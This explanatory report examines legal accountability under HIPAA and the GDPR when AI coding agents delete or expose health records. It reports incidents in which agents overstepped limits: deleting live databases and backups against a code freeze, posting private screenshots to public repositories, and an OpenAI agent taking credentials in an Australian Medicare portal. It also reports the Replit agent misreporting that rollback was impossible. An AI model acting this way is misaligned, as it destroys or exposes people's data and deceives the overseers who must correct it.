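# Who is accountable when an AI coding agent deletes or exposes health records

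## How coding agents reach health records, and the parties involved

An AI coding agent is software, built on a language model, that writes code and runs commands with limited human approval. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, write tests, update databases and set up servers. Some of the systems they work on hold medical records, which an agent with access can delete or make public. If one does, regulators, patients and business partners will ask who is accountable. The agent cannot pay a fine or compensate a patient, so the accountable party has to be a person or an organisation, and there are usually several candidates.

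*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials. It found that 28% of health care organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were testing them, while 72% of leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover agents in general, not only coding agents, and the survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells digital security products.

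### What an agent does in a working session

A session begins with a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests." A coding agent does the work itself, where a chatbot would give the developer advice to apply. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, one of the most widely used, lists the likely steps for this request: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. For larger jobs, the developer can have the agent explore the code and propose a plan before it changes anything.

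A coding agent combines a language model, which produces only text, with a surrounding program that engineers call the harness. The harness supplies tools, which are functions that read files, run commands or search the web. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, whose next output may request another. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) documented this design by building a minimal agent for teaching and research, with a central loop of 18 lines of code.

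The harness and the model can come from different companies. The tool maker sells the agent as a product, and the model provider supplies the language model. Anthropic makes both the Claude Code harness and Claude, the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex CLI can run on several models, including some on the developer's own computer, according to *From Translation to Superset* (2026).

The model retains nothing from one request to the next. As Valente explains, the harness therefore has to resend the relevant history each time, including the output of earlier tools. If the agent opens a file of patient records, the contents go to whatever machine runs the model, possibly repeatedly in a single session.

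The amount of human approval that coding agents require has changed quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded Claude Code as read-only by default, requiring the user's explicit approval for edits and commands. According to Anthropic's current guide, interactive terminal sessions start in "auto" mode, where a classifier (a second automated check) reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking the developer. Developers can switch to a manual mode, and organisations can set their own permission rules.

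Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than such rules. A developer may tell the agent at the start of a session never to touch the live database, but Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes even an instruction in a permanent project file as only a preference, and a permission rule as a control.

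The agent also works with the developer's access rights, so it can run any command the developer could run from the terminal. If the developer's computer holds credentials for a hospital database (passwords, keys or login tokens), the agent can often use them too. The *Handbook* adds that Claude Code can drive a browser where the developer is already logged in, connect to outside services under the developer's identity, and publish web pages. Some mistakes are easy to reverse because the harness saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that this protection does not extend to remote systems such as databases.

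### Routes to patient data

The live database is the most direct route. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested agents in cloud security investigations, giving Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read-only credentials and the cloud provider's command-line tool. The agents listed what the environment contained, then chose which objects to inspect. An agent that works this way can come across a table of patients that nobody mentioned in the request. Unlike the credentials in that test, a developer's everyday credentials may also let the agent write and delete data.

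Patient data also end up in places not designed to hold them. Developers need realistic data to test software, and a quick way to get some is to copy real records into a file in the project folder. The agent can then read that file and publish it along with the code. When a program fails on a particular record, the error message in the server log may include the patient's name or diagnosis, and an agent looking for the cause will read the log. A developer may also attach a screenshot that shows a real patient's data when asking the agent to fix a display fault.

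Health records can also reach an agent through prompts. *What AI Coding Tools Actually Promise in a HIPAA-Compliant World* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a developer who is debugging a scheduling program and pastes a function into an AI coding tool, without meaning to disclose anything. The function refers to a patient's eligibility window for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Unless the model runs on the developer's own machine, the prompt goes to an outside company, along with the files, logs and screenshots that enter the session by the other routes. An agent can therefore pass health records to a third party even when it works as intended.

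How long the records stay there depends on the account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the standard retention period for commercial customers of Claude Code is 30 days. Enterprise customers can arrange for zero retention, but under Anthropic's *Zero data retention* the company may still keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation. For a developer who uses a personal account and lets Anthropic train on the data, the period is five years. Claude Code also stores a plain-text transcript of each session, including any patient data in it, for 30 days by default on the developer's own computer, which the hospital may know nothing about.

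### Loss and exposure

An agent can harm these records through loss or exposure. Loss means the records are missing or incorrect, so a doctor cannot look up a patient's allergies or last scan. Exposure means unauthorised people can see them. A good backup can fully restore lost records, but it cannot undo an exposure, because nobody can take back copies that strangers have already made.

Deletion and exposure also call for different safeguards. Encryption makes stolen records unreadable to anyone without the key. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) points out in its guidance on *Cloud computing* that encryption does not keep records intact or available. Read-only credentials stop an agent from deleting a table but not from copying it elsewhere.

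Data loss seems to be more common than exposure, at least among reported cases. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits involving agents and computer files. Of these, 44% were overwrites, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. The files were not health records, and users may notice a missing file sooner than a leaked one.

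### The parties and their legal roles

A hospital collects patients' records and often pays a software contractor to run the system that stores them. The contractor employs the developer who directs the coding agent. A tool maker supplies the agent, a model provider supplies the model it runs on, and a cloud host rents out the servers that hold the database. Some companies have more than one of these roles. For instance, developers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the company that hosts the records may also deliver the model. The deploying organisation, here the contractor, is the one that puts the agent to work on its own or its clients' systems.

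In the United States, the main law on these relationships is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information held by the organisations HIPAA binds. HHS divides these organisations into covered entities and business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses (which convert health data into standard formats) and providers that conduct certain billing and payment transactions electronically. Business associates are outside parties that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI on a covered entity's behalf.

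Subcontractors that handle PHI for a business associate are business associates too. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules with official commentary, defines a subcontractor as a person to whom a business associate delegates a function. Each party in the chain needs a contract, called a business associate agreement (BAA), with the next. According to HHS, business associates are also directly liable under the HIPAA rules, which its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces. HHS's *Covered entities* page states that a company that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA.

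Whether a technology company is a business associate depends on its access to PHI. In HHS's view, a company that sells software to a hospital becomes a business associate if it hosts patient information on its own server or looks at it while troubleshooting, but not merely by selling the software. BCLP's *The HIPAA Trap (Part 2)* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, applies the same test and says that a company is not a business associate if its service requires no use or disclosure of PHI. A cloud host is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key.

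A tool maker whose program never sends it patient data therefore stays outside HIPAA. A model provider that receives PHI in prompts on the contractor's behalf appears to fit the definition of a subcontractor. Jordan Cohen, a partner at the law firm Akerman, says in TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools* that information from a health care provider remains PHI as it passes through AI systems from one business associate to the next, unless someone properly de-identifies it.

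The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a different pair of roles, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) defines in *General provisions*. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or with others, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR requires a contract between them, called a data processing agreement. Processing includes storage, disclosure, erasure and destruction, so an agent processes personal data whether it deletes a table of patient records or publishes it.

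The labels "controller" and "processor" determine who must comply with which rules, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A contractor does not become a controller merely by picking a coding agent. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the GDPR concepts of controller* summarises the 2020 draft of the guidelines, which lets a processor decide practical matters such as which software to use. The EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR, but member states want to keep its definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026).

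The table shows the role that each party would usually have.

| Party | Role under HIPAA | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Covered entity | Controller |
| Software contractor | Business associate | Processor |
| Developer | Member of the contractor's workforce | Person acting under the processor's authority |
| Tool maker | None without access to PHI; otherwise business associate | None without access to personal data; otherwise usually a processor |
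| Model provider | Business associate, as a subcontractor, if it receives PHI for the contractor | Usually a further processor, if it receives personal data for the contractor |
| Cloud host | Business associate, as a subcontractor, even if it cannot read the data | Usually a further processor |

### An invented example

The following case is fictional. A software contractor keeps a hospital's records on 40,000 patients in a database on a cloud host's servers. One of the contractor's developers uses a coding agent from a tool maker, and the agent runs on another company's model. The hospital is in the United States, so HIPAA applies. If it were in the EU, the GDPR would apply.

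In event A, the developer asks the agent to repair a fault in the records system. The agent finds a stored credential with full rights over the database and deletes the live database and its backups. There is no sign that any outsider saw the records, but the contractor can no longer supply them to the hospital.

In event B, the developer has copied the records of 1,200 real patients into a test file and left it in the project folder. The agent uploads the project, including the test file, to a public code site, where anyone can download it. The live database is undamaged.

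Nobody asked the agent to delete or publish patient records in either event, but almost everyone involved contributed to the outcome. The developer gave the agent its task, and the contractor left a powerful credential where the agent could use it. The tool maker chose which actions the agent could take without asking, and the model provider's model produced the commands. Tool makers and model providers may see it differently. On its *Claude Code* product page, Anthropic describes the developer as retaining control over which changes are committed, meaning saved to the project's code.

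Views differ on who should be accountable when a coding agent deletes or exposes health records, with three main positions. One is that the deploying organisation is accountable under existing law, because it chose the agent and gave it access to the records. Another is that tool makers and model providers should be accountable too, because they design the agent's behaviour and safeguards. Others argue for liability rules specific to agents, such as strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even without proof of fault.

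## Incidents in which AI agents deleted or exposed data

Real incidents have closely resembled the two invented events, though most occurred outside health care. Coding agents have deleted live business databases and published internal screenshots, and other AI tools have exposed patient data at hospitals. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Australian health statistics, but OpenAI and the Australian government both say it reached no patient-level records.

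### Deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meaning nothing on the live system was supposed to change. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still run commands against the live database.

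When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it said that it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It also said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (the data in live use) while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He said that Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

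PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, had a harder recovery. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a social media post on 25 April 2026, a day after it happened, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* summarised the post. Three separate companies supplied PocketOS's coding agent (Cursor), the model it ran on (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) and the cloud hosting for its data (Railway).

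The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. By Crane's account, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway without asking anyone. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds, and it removed both the production database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane added that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that its access tokens worked across all environments, so a token for test work also gave access to live data.

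PocketOS still had a full backup, but it was three months old. Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their more recent bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway had not offered a way to recover the rest of the data when Tom's Hardware published its report. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage, although an AI system wrote the entry's summary. Crane puts more blame on Railway than on the agent.

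Neither database held health records, but the PocketOS case is very similar to event A, the invented deletion at a hospital. Car rental companies could rebuild some of their bookings from payments and emails. A hospital that lost three months of test results and prescriptions might get some of them back from laboratories and pharmacies, but it would have to keep treating patients in the meantime.

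### Screenshots on public code pages

Coding agents have also published confidential material while doing what a developer had asked. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that the research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories (project folders). They included customer billing records and screenshots of unreleased features.

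The cause was that GitHub accepts image uploads to a proposed code change only through a web browser, while coding agents work from the command line. Developers who ask an agent to fix a display fault may also ask for proof that the fix works, and a screenshot is the obvious proof. To show reviewers these screenshots, some agents put them in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

An AI agent can expose data without any access to a company's live systems beyond what the developer's task already involves. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. Security staff missed the leak because the agent was working from the developer's laptop and outside the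 company's own area of GitHub. The screenshots were still public when Glow Labs got in touch. Across the investigation, 93% of cases involved repositories that employees had created under their own usernames.

The practice also spread within organisations. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, an open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers. In several large organisations, the agent rather than a developer had found the program. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable "skill" within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

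Glow Labs then reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent could not attach screenshots from a private repository, so it created a public one for them. The explanation is better supported than in the deletion cases because outside researchers saw an agent do the same thing under controlled conditions. Glow Labs began notifying the organisations on 9 September 2026 and believes others are likely affected. It recommends that security teams, rather than individual developers, control how agents are configured.

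Markovic does not mention patient records among the images. Glow Labs did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check whether any of them work in health care. But the same steps could easily expose patient data. If the screen under repair had shown a list of appointments instead of utility bills, the agent would have published names and perhaps diagnoses, much as in event B.

### Patient data and other AI tools

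Two hospital cases involved patient data, but neither involved a coding agent. In 2024, a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of physicians at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, through a recurring calendar invitation. According to Bettelheim, the agent transcribed discussions of seven patients' health information and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent didn't need a password for the hospital's records because the invitation gave it access to the meeting where doctors discussed them. Ontario's privacy regulator later set out who was responsible, and its reasoning is relevant to how privacy laws outside the United States treat such tools.

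The second case involved more patients. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The upload led to an investigation and an offer of credit monitoring, a service that warns people of possible identity theft. The AI tool only received data that a person sent, much as happens when a developer pastes a patient's record into a coding agent's prompt.

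### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. The government agency Services Australia runs both the programme and the portal.

The agent was doing research for OpenAI, not writing software. It was asked to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog's summary of the public accounts, reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures and then took actions the company had not authorised. The model was experimental and for internal use only, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*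 (2026) reports that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal.

Nobody at Services Australia had chosen this agent or given it credentials. OpenAI was the deploying organisation, the tool maker and the model provider, and its agent happened to reach the agency's system. In both invented events, by contrast, the contractor that looked after the records had also deployed the agent.

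On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at a senator's request. Information Age reconstructed the events from these documents. The table adds later steps from Bot Mutiny and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Source |
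|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Information Age |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | Information Age |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | Information Age |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email during a daily check | Information Age |
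| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real, and the security chief alerts other technology executives | Information Age |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security | Information Age; Bot Mutiny |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Information Age |
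| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | Bot Mutiny |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public and orders a review | Coker |

Some reports date the entry to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. Almost three months passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know about the incident. It found the activity while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

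OpenAI chose to wait the remaining month, saying it wanted to finish investigating and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It has since acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident. The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day and took five days to pass the warning on, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

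#### What the agent reached

OpenAI's account of the data changed within three weeks. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and no evidence that the model had deleted data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's later post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The email was therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, about the credentials.

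OpenAI still maintains that its agents accessed no individual patient records, and the government agrees as far as it can tell. Albanese described the incident as "minor" for personal privacy but still serious. These assurances are plausible for a portal that publishes statistics, but nobody had independently confirmed them by early October, and neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs. Reporters disagree about what the portal contained. Coker describes its information as non-sensitive, while Smalley and Greig refer to a portal containing private information.

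Accounts also differ on whether, and how far, the agent broke in. Reporters at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found that a 2025 upgrade had opened parts of it to guests. They suggested that the agent may have used access the site offered to anyone, and that some of the files it wrote may have been chart images that the portal produces automatically. Their analysis came out before OpenAI's post and does not explain how the model obtained credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, took a harsher view, concluding that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity, according to Bettelheim.

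OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model obtained technical information, including logs, through a public mapping tool. The agents also retrieved apparently public statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not tell the Institute until 24 September because it considered the activity too minor to meet its disclosure threshold.

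#### The outcome

OpenAI apologised in its post at the end of September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October to answer for the incident. The company offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a security fund. It also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so agents there now see only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

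On 10 November, ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from the government's review without publishing the findings behind them. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and the case has become an argument for holding model providers legally accountable.

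### How close the cases come to health records

No coding agent is confirmed to have deleted or exposed patient records in any of these six cases. Each case has only some of these elements, as the table shows.

| Case | Was it a coding agent? | Did it involve patient records? | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Yes | No | Lost, then recovered |
| PocketOS | Yes | No | Lost, with an old backup available |
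| Screenshots on GitHub | Yes | None reported | Exposed |
| Ontario hospital | No, a meeting agent | Yes, seven patients | Exposed |
| Johns Hopkins | No, a worker's upload | Yes, 3,182 patients | Exposed |
| Medicare portal | No, a research agent that ran commands | No, according to OpenAI and the government | Non-public files exposed |

Such an event may already have happened, and it is not necessarily unlikely. The outcomes in the first three cases depended on which systems the coding agents could reach and what they could do there, not on whether the data concerned cars or executives. Health care organisations use similar databases and code sites, so the cases support the claim that event A and event B could happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they would.

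The case reports don't establish how often AI agents delete or expose data, because they include neither the total number of failures nor the number of opportunities for failure. Glow Labs counted exposed images and affected organisations, but without knowing how many organisations let agents post screenshots, we can't tell whether 300 organisations is a large share. Similarly, two well-known deletions nine months apart could reflect a rare fault or a common one that mostly goes unreported.

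The Imprivata survey does not fill this gap, because its published figures cover the use of agents and opinions about them, not incidents. Bettelheim reports that 88% of the 250 officials expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy. Together with the survey's adoption figures, this suggests that more agents will soon have access to patient data. Sean Kelly, chief medical and growth officer of Imprivata, which sells security products, used the findings to argue for credentials that limit an agent to one task for a specified time. This may well be good advice, and the PocketOS case supports it, but the survey does not measure whether such credentials work.

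Many incidents probably never become public. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS are known because the people affected posted about them. Outside researchers found the screenshots, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident only because another incident had prompted it to look. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that if a leading AI lab cannot see what its own agent is doing in real time, other organisations should assume they cannot either without dedicated monitoring. A small medical practice that built its own patient software with a coding agent would find detection even harder, since it may have no security staff. A hospital that quickly restores a deleted table from a backup may see little reason to tell anyone outside.

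Even in the public cases, the explanation of what went wrong often comes from only one party. Crane had an obvious interest in how readers divided the blame between PocketOS and its suppliers, and OpenAI investigated its own agent. The SaaStr case is somewhat better supported because Masad confirmed the deletion that Lemkin had described.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence too. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied in part, "I guessed instead of verifying." A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the result can be fluent but false, though several news stories treat such replies as confessions. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a wrong answer about whether a rollback would work, which was easy to check. An investigator needs records other than the agent's later account to establish which command ran, whose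 credential it used and who gave the instruction.

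## Why HIPAA holds the organisation responsible for the agent

On the view that existing law is enough, investigators can identify the accountable party even if they never learn why an agent ran a particular command, because HIPAA places its duties on covered entities and business associates. A coding agent is a tool these organisations use to handle patient data, like a database program or a backup script, and they have to protect the data whatever tools they use.

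HIPAA's definitions support holding the organisation responsible. *General Administrative Requirements*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines a business associate as a "person" who handles PHI for a covered entity. It defines the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under an organisation's direct control. A "person" is a human being, a company or another public or private entity. It would be hard to argue that a computer program is an entity, because a program cannot sign a contract or pay a penalty. A coding agent therefore has no HIPAA duties of its own, and the duties stay with the organisation that uses it.

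An organisation can also violate HIPAA without meaning to. In its commentary on the current enforcement rules, HHS explained that the lowest category of violation covers organisations that did not know of the violation and would not have known even with reasonable diligence (Federal Register, 2013). A contractor therefore cannot avoid a violation just by showing that nobody expected the agent's behaviour, although what the contractor knew affects the penalty.

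### Security Rule duties

HIPAA's Security Rule protects electronic PHI and binds business associates directly. Section 164.306 in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* requires an organisation to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic PHI it creates, receives, maintains or transmits. The organisation must also protect the data against threats it can reasonably anticipate. After the well-known deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, few organisations could convincingly say they had no reason to anticipate an agent deleting a database.

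Many of the detailed measures are either "required" or "addressable." According to BCLP, an organisation may skip an addressable measure only if it documents why the measure is unreasonable for its situation and adopts an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable. The table lists the duties that matter most for coding agents.

| Duty | Section | What the organisation must do | How a coding agent affects it |
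|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis (required) | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A) | Assess the risks to its electronic PHI accurately and thoroughly | The agent can reach data through credentials, logs and test files |
| Risk management (required) | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B) | Reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level | The organisation can narrow the agent's access or keep it away from live systems |
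| Access control | 164.312(a)(1) | Allow access only to people or programs with access rights | The agent may use any credential it finds |
| Unique user identification (required) | 164.312(a)(2)(i) | Give users a unique name or number | The agent often works under the developer's login |
| Integrity | 164.312(c)(1) | Protect PHI from improper alteration or destruction | The agent can overwrite or delete records |
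| Data backup (required) | 164.308(a)(7)(ii)(A) | Keep retrievable, exact copies | The agent may be able to delete the copies too |
| Disaster recovery (required) | 164.308(a)(7)(ii)(B) | Have procedures to restore lost data | A single command can remove a whole database |

A risk analysis can go out of date. Section 164.308(a)(8) requires organisations to re-evaluate their security when their environment or operations change. Giving developers a tool that runs its own commands seems to be such a change. An organisation cannot assess a tool it does not know about, so the unapproved AI tools that most leaders in the Imprivata survey reported are a compliance problem even before they cause any harm.

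OCR is paying particular attention to these two duties. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), a law firm's account of a conference in April, reports that OCR will widen its enforcement campaign on risk analysis to include organisations that lack a detailed risk management plan. *Wade's Health Law Highlights for June 2, 2026* (Emmert, 2026) summarises a presentation in which OCR explained that outside certificates of HIPAA compliance do not satisfy the risk management duty, so buying a product with a compliance badge is not enough.

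The access control standard is the best evidence that the rule already covers software, because it limits access to "those persons or software programs" that have access rights under the organisation's policies. A developer's permission to use the live database does not automatically extend to every program the developer starts. If the contractor never decided what its coding agent may access, its access policy has a gap, whether or not the agent does any damage.

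The requirement for unique user identification fits agents less well. eCFR defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, so the rule does not clearly require a separate identity for an agent that works under a developer's login. A separate identity would still be sensible, because it would let the contractor restrict the agent without restricting the developer and help investigators tell their actions apart in the audit log. A password shared by several developers and their agents is a more obvious failure, because it does not identify any individual user.

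Under the rule's definition, data has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it "in an unauthorized manner." A deletion can be unauthorised even if the agent's credential allowed it, because a credential determines what the agent is able to do, not what the organisation has permitted. If the credential were enough, as a contractor might argue, an employee who used a valid login to wipe a database out of spite would also have been authorised. Unauthorised destruction is also a "security incident," which business associates must agree by contract to report to the covered entity, even if the deletion turns out not to be a reportable breach.

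The backup rule requires exact copies that the organisation can retrieve, but it does not specify how often to make them or where to keep them. If PocketOS had been a health care company, its recent backups would not have met this requirement, because they were lost along with its live data.

Under section 164.306(b), an organisation may consider its size, its technical capabilities, the cost of a measure, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risk when deciding how to meet all these duties. A two-doctor practice does not need the security staff of a hospital chain, but it still needs to have thought about the agent. Some of the most useful precautions, such as keeping live credentials out of project folders, cost very little.

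### The minimum necessary standard

The Privacy Rule governs how organisations use and disclose PHI. Its section 164.502(b) requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum PHI necessary for the purpose. The standard has exceptions, such as disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, but the treatment exception does not cover software repair.

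A developer fixing a calendar display rarely needs real diagnoses and can usually test with invented patients. If a fault appears only with one patient's record, the developer may have good reason to open that record, but letting an agent read the whole table to find that record is much harder to justify. Because the harness resends earlier tool output with each request, one overly broad query can also send the same records to the model provider many times.

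### Whether software can be an "agent" under section 160.402(c)

HIPAA uses the word "agent" in an older legal sense, for someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Section 160.402(c), in eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, makes a covered entity liable for violations by its agents, including workforce members and business associates, when they act within the scope of the agency. A business associate is liable for its own agents in the same way. Who counts as an agent depends on the federal common law of agency, the principles that federal courts have developed case by case.

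Software probably does not qualify as an agent under section 160.402(c). US agency law has traditionally treated an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, and a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The word "including" in the section leaves room for agents other than workforce members and business associates, but HHS's commentary discusses only people and organisations.

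Whether the coding agent is legally an instrument or an agent makes little difference to the contractor's liability. If it is an instrument, the contractor is responsible for how its developer used it, because the developer is a workforce member and therefore an agent in the legal sense. If a court treated the coding agent itself as a legal agent, the contractor would be liable for what it did within the scope of its work. HHS interprets that scope broadly. According to the Federal Register, conduct generally stays within scope when it happens during the assigned work, even if the agent was careless, made a mistake or disregarded a specific instruction. A coding agent that deletes a database during a code freeze fits that description fairly well.

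Treating software as a legal agent could even help the organisation slightly. HHS says conduct is generally outside the scope of agency if it serves only the agent or a third party, or serves no purpose of the organisation. A contractor could try to argue that its coding agent had acted outside that scope. The argument would often fail, since even the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was still looking for the figures its task required. Even if it succeeded, it would not excuse the contractor's own failures, such as a missing backup.

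Section 160.402(c) matters more for the hospital's relationship with the contractor. Before 2013, a hospital could avoid liability for a business associate that was its agent if it had a proper contract and did not know of a pattern of violations. HHS removed this exception so that organisations would remain liable for duties they had delegated. One commenter objected that this amounted to strict liability for third parties the hospital did not control, and HHS replied that such third parties are not the hospital's agents.

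A contractor is generally the hospital's agent if the hospital has the right to control the work as it proceeds by giving further instructions. This holds even if the hospital never uses that right and the contract says "independent contractor." The contractor is generally not an agent if the hospital can only amend the contract or sue for breach. The hospital's expertise also matters. In an example from HHS, a small provider hires a company to remove identifying details from its records. The company would probably not be an agent, because the provider would not know enough to direct the work. Many hospitals similarly lack the expertise to direct database maintenance.

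The same test applies between the contractor and a model provider. I don't think sending prompts amounts to directing the provider's work under agency law, because a prompt directs a program and gives the contractor no say in how the provider runs its business. One could argue otherwise, since a prompt is an instruction and the contractor gives one with every request.

### When a tool maker or model provider becomes a business associate

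As with any technology company, a tool maker's or model provider's status under HIPAA depends on whether it handles PHI for the contractor, which depends on where the agent's prompts are sent.

| Set-up | Tool maker | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the model both run on the contractor's machines | Not a business associate | Not a business associate |
| The agent sends prompts containing PHI straight to the model provider | Not a business associate, unless it receives PHI some other way, such as in error reports | Business associate |
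| The prompts pass through the tool maker's servers first | Business associate | Business associate |
| The contractor uses the model through a cloud host | Depends on whether it receives PHI | Business associate only if PHI reaches it as well as the cloud host |

A promise to delete prompts immediately does not change this, because receiving PHI is enough.

When a model reads patient records on its provider's computers to diagnose a fault, part of the contractor's maintenance work happens on those computers. This makes the provider's position look much closer to a cloud host's than to that of a company selling software on a disc. It also weakens an argument the provider could make, that it only sells a tool and is not a subcontractor because a contractor that buys access to a model has not delegated any work.

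Under section 164.308(b), the contractor must obtain the BAA with the model provider. The hospital does not need its own, so it may depend on the contractor to have one in place. If a developer pastes records into a personal account, there will usually be no BAA. Without one, the contractor has violated HIPAA even if the provider keeps the data safe.

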